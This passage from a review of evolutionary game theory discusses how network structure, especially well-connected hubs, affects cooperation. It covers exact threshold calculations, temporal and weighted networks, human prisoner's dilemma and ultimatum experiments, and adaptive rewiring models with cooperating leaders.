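Allen and colleagues replaced these approximations with an exact condition for any fixed network under death-birth updating. They derived it by tracing strategies backwards. Each player got their strategy from a contact, who got it from one of their own contacts, and so on, so a player's line of ancestors is a random walk through the network. Two players whose lines have met have the same strategy.

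Place one walker on player i and another on player j. At each tick, one of the two, chosen at random, moves to a random contact. The average number of ticks until they meet is τ_ij, and it also equals the average time for which i and j have different strategies after a single new strategy appears, if payoffs do not matter. Now choose a player with probability proportional to its degree, walk n random steps from there, and call the average of τ between the start and the end of the walk t_n. Selection favours cooperation if

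−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃)

where T is the average time until one strategy has taken over. The left side is a cooperator's payoff over that time. It pays c throughout and receives b while its contact also cooperates, which lasts for T − t₁. The right side is the payoff of a rival two steps away, who cooperates for T − t₂ and whose own contact cooperates for T − t₃. T cancels, which leaves a threshold of

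(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

Four players in a row, A–B–C–D, have four different meeting times by symmetry. If the walkers start on A and B, the next step brings them together with probability 3/4, and otherwise B's walker moves to C, so τ_AB = 1 + τ_AC/4. Similarly, τ_BC = 1 + τ_AC/2, τ_AD = 1 + τ_AC, and τ_AC = 1 + τ_BC/2 + τ_AB/4 + τ_AD/4. Solving these gives τ_AC = 32/7, τ_AB = 15/7, τ_BC = 23/7 and τ_AD = 39/7.

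A one-step walk is equally likely to use each of the three links, so t₁ is the average of 15/7, 23/7 and 15/7, which is 53/21. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 2/3 and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ = 32/21. A three-step walk ends at a neighbor across an outer link with probability 1/2, at a neighbor across the middle link with probability 5/12, and at the opposite end of the row with probability 1/12, so t₃ = 61/21. The threshold is therefore t₂/(t₃ − t₁) = 32/(61 − 53) = 4.

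If the same three links instead connect A to each of the others, the network is a star, and t₁ and t₃ are both 2. The difference is 0, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation. The outer players compete only with each other, and all of them play only with A. A cooperating outer player gets the same from A as its rivals do and also loses c. With accumulated payoffs, for which Allen and colleagues give a separate formula, the row still has a threshold of 4 and the star still has none.

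The table adds the two ten-player networks from the first section.

| Network | Mean degree | Variance in degree | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a row | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Star of four | 1.5 | 0.75 | No value is enough |
| Ring of ten | 2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Ten players with one hub | 2 | 5.6 | 23.2 |

### Why hubs raise the threshold

When payoffs do not matter, a player's strategy takes over with probability proportional to that player's degree, because others consult a well-connected player more often. In the ten-player network with one hub, the hub has 9 of the 20 link ends, so its strategy takes over 45% of the time, compared with 5% for the strategy of a player with one contact. This advantage is the same whether the hub cooperates or defects, so the outcome depends largely on which strategy the hub starts with, and small differences in payoff have little effect.

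Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, derive an approximate threshold that makes the penalty visible. They ignore correlations between the strategies of neighbouring players. If all ties are equally strong and d is the average degree, the result is

(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2η)/(N/d − 2η)

η is the mean squared degree divided by the squared mean degree, which is 1 when everybody has the same number of contacts. Dividing the numerator and denominator by η gives the threshold for a network of N/η players with equal degrees, so unequal contacts make a population behave like a smaller one. The one-hub network has an η of 2.4 and behaves like about four players with two contacts each, who can hardly sustain cooperation. The approximation gives this network a threshold of 26, close to the exact 23.2. Unequal contacts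 raise the threshold less in larger networks. With 100 players, an average degree of 4 and an η of 2.07, which Wang, Yi and colleagues report for a scale-free example, the formula gives about 4.6, compared with 4.3 for equal degrees.

Allen and colleagues calculated the exact threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. On 29% of them cooperation can never be favoured, and on the rest the threshold was always above the average degree. The variance in degree does not determine the threshold by itself, since they also found six-player networks with identical lists of degrees and different thresholds. Two large stars joined by a link between their hubs have a threshold of 2.5, compared with 3 if the link joins two outer players. If many stars have all their hubs linked to each other, the threshold falls to 1.5, below the average degree of 2. Links between hubs also helped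 cooperators in Santos and Pacheco's simulations.

### Why the simulations found the opposite

The findings of Allen and colleagues are compatible with those of Santos and Pacheco because the two groups measured different things under different conditions. Santos and Pacheco measured how many players cooperate in the long run when half of them start as cooperators. Allen and colleagues calculated fixation probabilities, which describe a single initial cooperator, who lacks the cooperating contacts that gave hubs their advantage.

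Selection strength also matters. In the simulations, a defecting hub lost its high payoff when its contacts copied it. Under weak selection with δ = 0.01, a drop in its payoff from 7.5 to 0 lowers its fitness only from 1.075 to 1, so others copy it almost as often as before. The process that removes defecting hubs therefore has little effect. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, another 2006 paper by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, already contrasted the two lines of work as strong and weak selection.

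The way payoffs are counted does not explain the disagreement. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, used accumulated payoffs and still found a higher threshold on fixed scale-free networks than on networks with equal degrees. However, like Ohtsuki and colleagues, they used the b/c game, in which cooperating hubs do worse than in Santos and Pacheco's weak prisoner's dilemma.

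The mathematical results also differ from Santos and Pacheco's model in the copying rule. They are usually derived for players who all update equally often, but under Santos and Pacheco's rule hubs are slow to change. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) studies players who reconsider their strategies at different rates and finds that scale-free networks can then help a lone cooperator take over.

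In their 2023 preprint, *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation*, Li and colleagues recommend checking every result with both methods.

### Weakening the hubs' ties

Three recent papers look for conditions under which unequal degrees help a lone cooperator after all. They bear only on the third step of the loop, because in all three, a player's strategy has no effect on who is linked to whom.

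Wang, Yi and colleagues keep the network fixed and vary the strength of its ties, which sets both how often two players interact and how likely they are to copy each other. They make each tie's strength proportional to 1/(d_i d_j), where d_i and d_j are the degrees of the two players it joins. This weakens ties between hubs and strengthens ties between poorly connected players. They do this because cooperation does best when a player who picks a random contact is likely to be picked in return. Allen and colleagues had shown that if each player has one partner and that tie is strong enough, cooperation can succeed at any b/c above 1.

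In the one-hub network of ten players, two players are linked to each other as well as to the hub, and the tie between them becomes more than four times as strong as their ties to the hub. By Allen and colleagues' exact formula, the threshold falls from 23.2 to 3.3, not far above the ring's 2.7.

Wang, Yi and colleagues applied their approximate formula to nearly 30,000 artificial networks of 100 players. With the weighted ties, the share that could support cooperation rose from 79% to 87%. In a well-known friendship network of 34 karate club members, the threshold fell from 7.35 to 3.68. It also fell in all 13 real networks they tested, including email, Facebook and collaboration networks. In simulations of four types of network with an average degree of about 4, the order reversed, so the networks with more unequal degrees favoured cooperation more than the one with equal degrees.

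This is a large effect, but part of it comes from removing inequality. In the scale-free example, η calculated from the total strength of each player's ties drops from 2.07 to 1.28, so hubs dominate less. The mechanism also differs from the one in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, because mutual cooperation appears mostly between players with few contacts and rarely between hubs. The tests take only the pattern of links from real networks and calculate the tie strengths from the formula, so they do not show that actual friendships follow it.

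### Networks that change over time

Li and colleagues studied networks whose links come and go. They began with networks of 200 players and an average degree of 6, either scale-free or with equal degrees, and activated a random fraction p of the links. One player updated in each round, and after every g rounds they drew a new random set of active links. Each run began with one cooperator and used δ = 0.01, and they estimated each fixation probability from 400,000 runs.

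With 30% of the links active, scale-free networks had a lower threshold than networks with equal degrees at every g tested, the reverse of the result for fixed networks. With 70% active, networks with equal degrees again had the lower threshold. The advantage of scale-free networks also shrank as g grew. This is expected because, if the links stay in place long enough, one strategy takes over before they change, and the network is effectively fixed.

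Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how fast strategies spread. A lone cooperator is less likely to take over a fixed scale-free network than a fixed network with equal degrees, but when it does, it takes less time, because strategies spread quickly through hubs. This speed matters more if the links soon change, because cooperators on a scale-free network have already formed a group by then, while those on a network with equal degrees are still few. As more links become active, the difference in speed narrows and the difference in fixation probability grows, until the scale-free network loses its advantage.

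They tested this on records of who was near whom at a conference, in a hospital ward, in a high school and in an office. They cut each record into periods and simulated cooperation on each period's contacts and on an artificial network with the same number of links spread almost equally. The real contacts gave a lone cooperator the better chance when periods lasted 30 minutes for the conference and hospital and two hours for the school and office, but the equal networks did when periods lasted six or twelve hours. The result therefore depends on how long a contact is taken to last, so it can be applied to a real population only if one knows how quickly its members change their behaviour compared with how quickly they change their contacts.

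The reversal held in the snowdrift game and for other ways of changing the links. But cooperation had the lowest chance when periods of scale-free and equal-degree networks alternated, presumably because groups formed on one network broke up on the next. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) found in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* that switching between networks can favour cooperation even if each network hinders it when fixed. They conclude that differences between players' positions tend to inhibit cooperation and that changes over time tend to promote it. This suggests that the hubs themselves may not be what promotes cooperation.

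### Hubs that rely on their own results

In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026), Xiaochen Wang lets players differ in how they choose their strategies. Each player i gives weight θ_i to its own current strategy and payoff, and the remaining weight to some number of contacts it consults. If θ_i is 0 and the player consults all its contacts, this is the death-birth rule. Players play the b/c game with averaged payoffs under weak selection.

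A high θ usually harms cooperators, because it makes them compete directly with their own contacts, who benefit from their help. On scale-free networks, however, cooperation did better when players with more contacts had a higher θ, and worse when they had a lower one. Where everybody had the same number of contacts, it made no difference who had the higher θ. As the hubs' θ rose, the threshold first increased and then fell. When other players also relied heavily on their own results, it could fall below its value for hubs with θ = 0.

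A plausible reason is that a hub that rarely changes gives its contacts time to copy it, after which a cooperating hub earns well and a defecting one does not. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) works out a similar mechanism under a rule that normally hinders cooperation, in which a player first reproduces and then replaces a contact. With suitable tie strengths, two players who are rarely replaced each acquire a set of followers. The two groups compete almost as units, with the cooperating group earning b − c per member and the defecting group earning nothing. Any network of at least six players with a path that visits them all can then favour cooperation at any b/c above 1.

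Xiaochen Wang tested the idea on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. The network, built from seven days of activity, had 464,853 developers and almost two million links. The 23,243 developers with the most links counted as hubs. Cooperation meant working on other people's projects the next day, 12 February 2025. The measure of θ combined how consistently a developer behaved across projects with how often they rejected changes proposed by outsiders. The table shows the average rate of cooperation among the hubs' contacts.

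| | Hub with low θ | Hub with high θ |
|---|---|---|
| Hub looked at none of its contacts' work that day | 0.327 | 0.375 |
| Hub looked at some of it | 0.444 | 0.544 |

Cooperation around hubs also fell and then rose as θ increased, as in the model. θ still predicted cooperation in regressions that compared hubs within the same group of projects and adjusted for their links and recent activity. Looking at contacts' work was not a reliable predictor in these regressions.

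This is weak evidence for the model. Rejecting outsiders' changes may reflect high standards or a popular project, and either could attract committed contributors. One day of work also cannot show whether anyone copied anyone else. Comparing hubs with other hubs does not test whether unequal degrees help cooperation, which would require comparing whole communities.

The paper comes closest to modelling the feedback between cooperation and network structure in a version where the network grows and newcomers prefer to link to players with a high θ. This preference lowered the threshold for cooperation compared with random linking, although it produced no large hubs. But θ does not depend on strategy in this version, so a cooperator attracts no more links than a defector with the same θ.

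## People placed on fixed networks

Most models in the last two sections assume that players notice what their contacts earn and tend to copy the higher earners. Experiments can test whether people behave this way and whether hubs help them cooperate. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran the largest early test, published in 2012 as *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

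In December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18, from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, played online for real money. The researchers placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 square lattice, where everybody had four contacts, and 604 on a network where the number of contacts ranged from 2 to 16 and roughly followed a power law. In each round, each student chose either to cooperate with all their contacts or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 10/7, or about 1.43, well inside the range where most of Santos and Pacheco's simulated players cooperated.

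The students kept the same contacts for 51 rounds. They then played a 59-round control in which the researchers gave everybody new contacts before each round.

Cooperation followed almost the same course on both networks. It started at about 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), a reanalysis, puts the later level nearer 35%. On the unequal network, students with many contacts cooperated about as often as those with few, though there were too few hubs for a precise comparison. In the control, cooperation was low from the start. That may partly reflect what the students had already learned, since the control always came second.

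### What the students responded to

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted straight lines to the chance that a student would cooperate, given the student's last move and the share of contacts who had just cooperated. The table gives the two ends of each line.

| Student's last move | Network | No contact cooperated | All contacts cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Lattice | 46% | 58% |
| Cooperated | Unequal | 48% | 60% |
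| Defected | Lattice | 35% | 20% |
| Defected | Unequal | 31% | 28% |

Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if their contacts had cooperated. Those who had just defected did not respond this way, and on the lattice they seemed to exploit cooperative contacts. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. A minority of students cooperated or defected most of the time, whatever their contacts did. The largest gap in earnings that a student could see did not predict the student's next move.

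Part of the moodiness may be an artifact of the experiment. When a student took longer than 20 seconds, the computer chose instead, and nine times out of ten it repeated the student's last move. The computer made about 10% of all moves. If the fits include these moves, they account for roughly 8 of the 20 or so percentage points between the cooperation rates of students who had just cooperated and those who had just defected.

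The fitted lines show why the network made so little difference. Suppose that everybody follows the lattice lines and that cooperators and defectors have equally cooperative contacts. If a share f of players cooperates now, the share in the next round is

f(0.457 + 0.122f) + (1 − f)(0.350 − 0.149f)

Starting from 60%, this gives 42%, then 38%, and settles at 37%. With the lines for the unequal network, it settles at 39%. The formula leaves out the number of contacts because people respond to the share of their contacts who cooperate. The calculation reproduces the fast early drop but not the slow decline that followed, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators gradually turning into defectors.

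Four of the same researchers had already predicted that the network would not affect cooperation, in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). They simulated a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, similar to the mix that Grujić, Fosco and colleagues had observed on a smaller lattice in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010). In the simulations, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a population where everyone meets everyone.

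The average number of contacts would matter more if people responded to the number of cooperating contacts instead of the share. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) compares the two cases using responses measured in an experiment. If people respond to the share, expected cooperation is about 35% on any network. If they respond to the number, it is about 33% with an average of 4 contacts and 42% with an average of 20. These estimates assume that contacts have only a weak influence, and they don't depend on how much the number of contacts varies from person to person.

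### Why hubs lose their power

In Santos and Pacheco's model, hubs spread cooperation because their contacts copied high earners. In the earlier example, a defector with two contacts, one of them a cooperating hub, sometimes switched to cooperating because the hub earned 5 and the defector 3. Based on the lines for the unequal network, a student in the defector's place would have a 28% probability of cooperating next, whatever the hub earned.

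Cooperating hubs would not stay cooperative. In the simulations, a hub whose contacts all cooperate has no defector to copy. In the experiment, students who had just cooperated, and whose contacts had all cooperated too, still defected in the next round about 40% of the time on average. Defecting hubs would also be less vulnerable than in the simulations, where their income fell when their contacts defected and this made others less likely to copy them. Among the students, a defecting hub's income still falls, but this doesn't make anyone less likely to copy it.

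However, the experiment was a weak test of the original argument, because the students could not see their contacts' total earnings. The screen showed what each contact had earned per link, multiplied by the viewer's own number of links. If a contact with two links had earned 10 points, a student with five links saw 25. A hub that earned a lot by playing many games therefore did not look like a high earner. This is equivalent to comparing average payoffs, which also removed most of the hubs' advantage in the simulations. The students ignored earnings per link, but they might have responded to totals.

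The network was also less unequal than one would expect from the label "scale-free". The intended number of contacts per student had a variance of about 4.6, compared with 3.2 for a random network with the same average. No student had more than 16 contacts, whereas the largest hubs in a simulated network of 10,000 players can have more than a hundred.

Other researchers have looked for copying on lattices, where everyone has the same number of contacts, so total earnings can be compared fairly. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, re-examined three experiments and found no significant evidence that people copy the highest earner or follow a pairwise rule like Santos and Pacheco's. Moody conditional cooperation fitted all three. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial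 Behavioral Experiments*, analysed 400 players and noted that the highest earner nearby is usually a defector, so anyone who switches to defection for another reason appears to be copying.

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) avoided this problem by changing what players could see. In the experiment, 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. All saw their contacts' choices, but only 80 also saw their contacts' total earnings. Those 80 were more likely to switch to the choice of a contact who earned more, and the effect grew with the difference in earnings. They also cooperated slightly less, because defectors earned more on these lattices. None of the studies in this group tested this copying with hubs whose total earnings were visible.

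### Rings on which cooperation lasted

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had mostly used games in which cooperation should fail according to theory. They tested the rule from the previous section, that selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds the number of contacts, k. Players were arranged in a ring, each with the same number of contacts, and a cooperator gave up 10 points per contact so that each contact received b points.

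In the first experiment, 109 participants from Yale played 50 rounds with two contacts each and a b/c of 6. Cooperation stayed high when they kept their contacts and declined when the researchers shuffled their positions every round. The second experiment, with 1,163 people recruited online, lasted 15 rounds and combined 2, 4 or 6 contacts (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady where b/c was above k and kept falling where it was at or below k. Cooperation also fell when the researchers shuffled the players, even with b/c above k.

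Where cooperation lasted, cooperators had formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. People also switched between cooperation and defection less often. A cooperator whose contacts all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c was above k and 14.1% of the time otherwise. The comparable figure for the Spanish students is about 40%, far too high for clusters to hold together.

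Rand and colleagues do not think the success proves that their players copied high earners. When b/c is above k, a cooperator with a single cooperating contact earns more than if everybody defected, so conditional cooperators who only want to avoid a loss would also keep cooperating.

The Spanish experiment is a problem for the rule. For games that do not split neatly into a benefit and a cost, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S), which is 17/3, or 5.7, for the Spanish payoffs. This ratio is higher than the four contacts on the lattice and the average of 3.1 on the unequal network, yet cooperation fell on both. Rand and colleagues reply that each network had only one run, and that school students may have experimented more than older players.

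Grujić and Lenaerts gave each player four contacts and set b/c to 5, so that the rule b/c > k would predict lasting cooperation. Cooperation instead fell from 50% to around 30% within about ten rounds, and they concluded that their results contradict those of Rand and colleagues. But the rule is for large populations. With 16 players, the exact threshold from the previous section, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), is 7, so theory did not predict cooperation at a ratio of 5. The table applies the same formula to the other experiments, except for the unequal network, where it uses the approximation by Wang, Yi and colleagues.

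| Experiment | Players per session | Contacts | b/c or equivalent | Threshold | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Fell |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal | 604 | 3.1 on average | 5.7 | About 3.2 | Fell |
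| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell |

Only the two Spanish networks contradict the theory, which assumes weak selection and players who copy others. They are also the only cases in the table with a single run.

The main limit of the ring experiments for studying the feedback loop is that everybody had the same number of contacts. They show that a fixed network can sustain cooperation among people, but not whether unequal numbers of contacts help or hurt. The Spanish study compared equal with unequal numbers, but it did not isolate the effect of inequality, because students on the lattice also had more contacts on average (4 against 3.1).

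### Strict players in the best-connected positions

Neither study controlled who occupied the hubs. A review by Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, lists the positions of the first cooperators among the possible reasons why experiments and simulations disagree. A later study by Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, did control positions, though in a different game. Angel Sánchez, who helped design the Spanish experiment, also worked on this study.

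They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of 100 points to a responder, who has set a minimum. If the offer is below the minimum, neither gets anything. Each group had 24 proposers and 24 responders. After 30 rounds with changing partners, the researchers identified the six responders with the highest minimums, whom they call leaders, and then fixed the network for another 30 rounds. In one treatment, every responder had four contacts. In the other two, six responders had seven contacts and the other 18 had three. The leaders held the six well-connected positions in one of these treatments and six of the poorly connected positions in the other.

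Offers were highest, at 47.9 on average, when the leaders were well connected, and lowest when everybody had four contacts. Han and colleagues explain this by self-interest. Most proposers offered roughly what would have earned them the most in the previous round. Suppose that leaders accept nothing below 40 and other responders accept 20. An offer of 40 always earns the proposer 60, while an offer of 20 earns 80 from other responders and nothing from leaders. The lower offer therefore earns more on average only if leaders hold less than a quarter of all links. They hold 7/16 of the links when they are well connected, exactly a quarter when everybody has four contacts, and 3/16 when they are poorly connected.

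This explanation is incomplete, because it implies that offers should be lower on an unequal network with poorly connected leaders than on the equal network, and in the experiment they were higher. Each treatment also had only two groups of 48 students. In a further treatment, the same people played first on the equal network and then on the unequal one with well-connected leaders. The average offer in the last ten rounds rose from 46.9 in the first stage to 49.5 in the second, and some of this small gain may come from practice.

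The study suggests that hubs can matter even when people do not copy high earners, if the right people occupy them. Han and colleagues expect leaders to promote cooperation in the same way in a prisoner's dilemma with punishment, but they did not test this. The difference between the games matters because a responder's high minimum hurts only the proposers who offer too little, whereas in the Spanish experiment a hub that answered defection with defection would also have hurt its cooperating contacts.

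The researchers assigned the leaders to the best positions. Han and colleagues suggest that if people could drop unfair partners, leaders would attract lasting contacts and become hubs on their own. Experiments on fixed networks cannot test this first step of the loop.

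## Defectors who drop each other, and the rise of cooperating leaders

A model in which cooperation and network structure shape each other has to let players change both their strategies and their contacts. Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2001) described one of the first in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*. Zimmermann and colleagues revised it slightly in 2004, and Eguíluz and colleagues analysed it at greater length. In this model, only defectors can choose new partners, which they do to find cooperators to exploit. Even so, cooperation ends up far higher than on a fixed network.

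In each round, everyone first plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with all their contacts and adds up the payoffs. Everyone then updates their strategy by copy-the-best. Finally, a player who has just copied a defecting contact drops that contact with probability p and links to someone chosen at random from the whole population. Players who earn at least as much as all their contacts are satisfied and change nothing. In the 2001 version, a dissatisfied defector could drop any of its defecting contacts, and mutual defection paid 0.1 instead of 0, but the results were much the same.

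Eguiluz, Zimmermann and San Miguel, in *Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma in an Adaptive Network*, justify the rule by what the two players on a link earn together. Two cooperators earn 2, and a cooperator and a defector earn T. Two defectors earn nothing, so both would like to look for other partners. In a mixed pair, the cooperator would like to leave but the defector would like to stay, and the model keeps the link.

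The player chosen as the new contact always accepts. Eguíluz and colleagues justify this by assuming that maintaining a contact doesn't reduce a player's payoff, so a new one can never leave anyone worse off. But a new contact can lower a player's payoff if there is a participation cost or if S is below 0.

The rule can help defectors in the short run, as the six-player example from the first section shows. One of the two exploited cooperators copies the defector. If this new defector keeps its old contacts, it earns 2.6 (T is 1.3), less than the best cooperator's 3, so the other four players go on cooperating. In the model of Eguíluz and colleagues, however, the new defector drops the original defector and links to the other exploited cooperator, so it has three cooperating contacts and earns 3.9. All three copy it in the next round, which leaves the last cooperator with only defecting contacts,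 and one round later everybody defects.

### Cooperation with and without rewiring

Cooperation usually did much better in larger populations. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a random network with an average degree of 8. A random 60% of players cooperated at the start, T varied from 1 to 2, and results were averaged over 100 runs. On a fixed network (p = 0), cooperation fell steadily as T rose and had almost disappeared by the upper end of the range. With p above 0, each run ended either with everyone defecting or in a frozen state where more than 80% of players cooperated. Eguíluz and colleagues reported more than 90% cooperating in that state, even at small p. Lowering p mainly made runs take longer to settle, from about 10 rounds at p = 1 to about 1,000 at p = 0.01.

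These averages leave out the runs that collapsed. With the collapse rates from the first section (6% of large populations and 80% of small ones) and 90% cooperation in the surviving runs, the average over all runs is about 85% in the large population and 18% in the small one.

The table shows results from the 2001 version, with 10,000 players and an average degree of 8. The leader is the cooperator with the most contacts, and the last three columns are for networks with p = 1.

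| T | Cooperators, fixed network | Cooperators, p = 1 | Leader's contacts | Best-connected defector's contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 90% | 99% | 26 | 11 |
| 1.35 | 58% | 99% | 41 | 12 |
| 1.55 | 38% | 99% | 54 | 12 |
| 1.75 | 3% | 98% | 57 | 13 |
| 1.95 | 1% | 96% | 72 | 14 |

In the starting network, the best-connected of the 10,000 players usually has about 20 contacts. The leaders therefore gain many contacts, especially at high T, but still have far fewer than the hubs of a scale-free network. At high T the degree distribution approaches an exponential one, in which the share of players with a given number of contacts falls by the same factor with each additional contact. The largest of 10,000 values from an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 is typically about 8 × ln 10,000, or 74, close to the leader's 72. Szabó and Fáth note that cooperation in this model is as high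 as on Santos and Pacheco's fixed scale-free networks, so cooperation can reach that level without such large hubs.

### Why the highest earner must be a cooperator

In a stationary state, nobody changes strategy or contacts any more. Suppose two defectors are linked in such a state and one earns less than the other. The poorer one then copies its highest-earning contact. If that contact cooperates, the poorer defector switches to cooperation. If that contact defects, the poorer defector eventually drops it. Either change means the state was not stationary. Two linked defectors can therefore remain only if they earn exactly the same, which Zimmermann and colleagues consider unlikely.

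In a stationary state, then, a defector d has only cooperating contacts and earns T times its degree. It must earn more than all of them, or it would copy one. Each of these contacts, i, has a richer defector next to it and will copy that defector unless another of its contacts, a cooperator j, earns even more:

E_j > E_d > E_i

Every defector therefore has a higher-earning cooperator two steps away, so the highest earner must be a cooperator. This leader cannot have a defecting contact, because the defector would copy it. Its payoff therefore equals its degree. At T = 1.75 the leader in the table earns 57, while the best-connected defector earns about 13 × 1.75, or 23.

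The average defector nevertheless earns more than the average cooperator. Defectors have about eight contacts, so at T = 1.75 a typical one earns 14. The other players, nearly all of whom cooperate, also have about eight contacts on average, so their average payoff is just under 8. On a fixed network, cooperators earn more on average. If strategies spread according to their average payoffs, as in the equation in the first section, the defectors would take over. Under copy-the-best they do not, because everyone a defector exploits also has a contact who cooperates and earns more than the defector.

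In this model, the remaining defectors can meet these conditions and survive among cooperators only if degrees are unequal. If everybody had the same degree, a defector with only cooperating contacts would earn more than any cooperator could, which would violate the conditions. Universal cooperation can last without unequal degrees, because it is stationary on any network.

The argument relies on players comparing accumulated payoffs. If they compared averaged payoffs, a defector with only cooperating contacts would outscore every cooperator, so every exploited cooperator would switch to defection. A participation cost h weakens the argument less. With T = 1.75 and 57 contacts against the best-connected defector's 13, the leader stays ahead until h is about 0.78. Other cooperators have smaller leads over nearby defectors and would lose them at a lower h.

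### What happens when a leader defects

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much cooperation depends on the leaders. In a run with T = 1.7, players kept their contacts for 200 rounds and then began to rewire with p = 1. Cooperation swung widely for about 100 rounds and settled at a high level. In round 500 the researchers forced the highest earner to defect. This set off a cascade of defection and then more large swings, until a new cooperative state formed.

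The avalanche spreads through the players who copy the leader. A leader with 55 cooperating contacts earns 55 while it cooperates and 93.5 once it defects. Its contacts were already copying it, so they now defect too, and the players who copy them follow. Eguíluz and colleagues mapped these chains of copying in a run at T = 1.75 and found that about half of the 10,000 players copied the top leader, directly or through others.

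The 2001 paper reports that changing an ordinary player's strategy usually had only a brief effect. For example, a player with eight cooperating contacts would earn 13.6 by defecting at T = 1.7. If one of its contacts is a leader who earns 50, the player goes back to cooperating in the next round.

Avalanches also start without any interference, before the population has settled. A defector looking for a new partner may happen to pick a leader. If the leader earns more, the defector copies it and becomes a cooperating contact, which raises the leader's earnings further. If the defector earns more, the leader copies it and an avalanche begins. At p close to 1, the leader usually earned the most in the population. At T = 1.75 and p around 0.05, leaders grew slowly enough for a defector to overtake them occasionally, and some runs ended in universal defection.

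Cooperation can recover if at least one cooperator still earns more than the defectors around it, because defectors keep linking to it at random and then copying it. In one run from the 2001 paper, almost everyone defected by round 150, but a very rich leader remained and cooperation was rising again by round 200.

An influential player can cause such a collapse even on a network that never changes. In *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence* (2002), Kim, Trusina and colleagues put 1,024 players on a square lattice with eight contacts each. About a fifth of them could also see and copy one influential player elsewhere on the lattice. With T = 1.3 and averaged payoffs, about 76% of the players normally cooperated, but cooperation sometimes dropped suddenly and then recovered more slowly. The drops began when the influential player defected while seven of its eight neighbours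 cooperated. Its average payoff was then 7 × 1.3/8, or 1.14, which is more than the 1 that a cooperator surrounded by cooperators receives. With six cooperating neighbours, its average would have been only 0.975.

Leaders have this much power because everybody copies the highest earner nearby. The Spanish students in the previous section did not copy this way, so a defecting leader would probably have had much less effect on them. Other copying rules can also weaken hubs. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) simulated a game in which players contribute to a shared pool on a fixed scale-free network. When players also conformed to others, hubs' payoff advantage became fragile, and under the conditions tested the population ended in either total cooperation or total defection.

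### Noise and the starting share of cooperators

The population has time to rebuild after a single forced change, but it may not under continuous noise. When players occasionally switched strategy at random, avalanches occurred spontaneously and cooperation became less secure. In the 2001 paper, cooperating leaders still dominated for nearly all T between 1 and 2 if the switches were rare enough. More frequent switches made universal defection more likely, and above some value of T, which depended on the amount of noise, all players always ended up defecting.

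In the run at T = 1.7, cooperation took about 100 rounds to settle after rewiring began, which gives a rough idea of how long it needs to recover after a leader defects. If every player, including the leader, switched at random once in 1,000 rounds on average, there would usually be time to recover. At once in 100 rounds, the next leader would often defect before cooperation had recovered from the last avalanche.

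A low starting share of cooperators makes collapse more likely, but it made little difference in the runs that survived. The collapses may happen because some cooperator must still earn more than the defectors around it after the first few rounds of copying, and this is rarer when few players cooperate at the start. The 2001 paper instead attributes them to cooperation spreading only if cooperators earn more on average than defectors. That cannot be the reason, because defectors earn more on average at any starting share when strategies are placed at random.

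This would also explain why small populations collapse more often. If each group of 1,000 players has a 20% chance of producing such a survivor, matching the 80% of small runs that collapsed, then ten independent groups would all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. That is not far from the 6% observed with 10,000 players. Once everybody defects, links keep changing but nobody has a cooperator to copy, so cooperation cannot return unless players switch strategy at random.

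### Which steps of the loop the model shows

Cooperators gain contacts in this model, although players don't seek them out. New links go to players at random, so on average cooperators and defectors receive them at the same rate. But players drop only defectors they have copied, so someone who keeps cooperating never loses a contact, while a successful defector loses the players it has converted. Cooperating leaders also gain a lot in payoff, but the average cooperator still earns less than the average defector.

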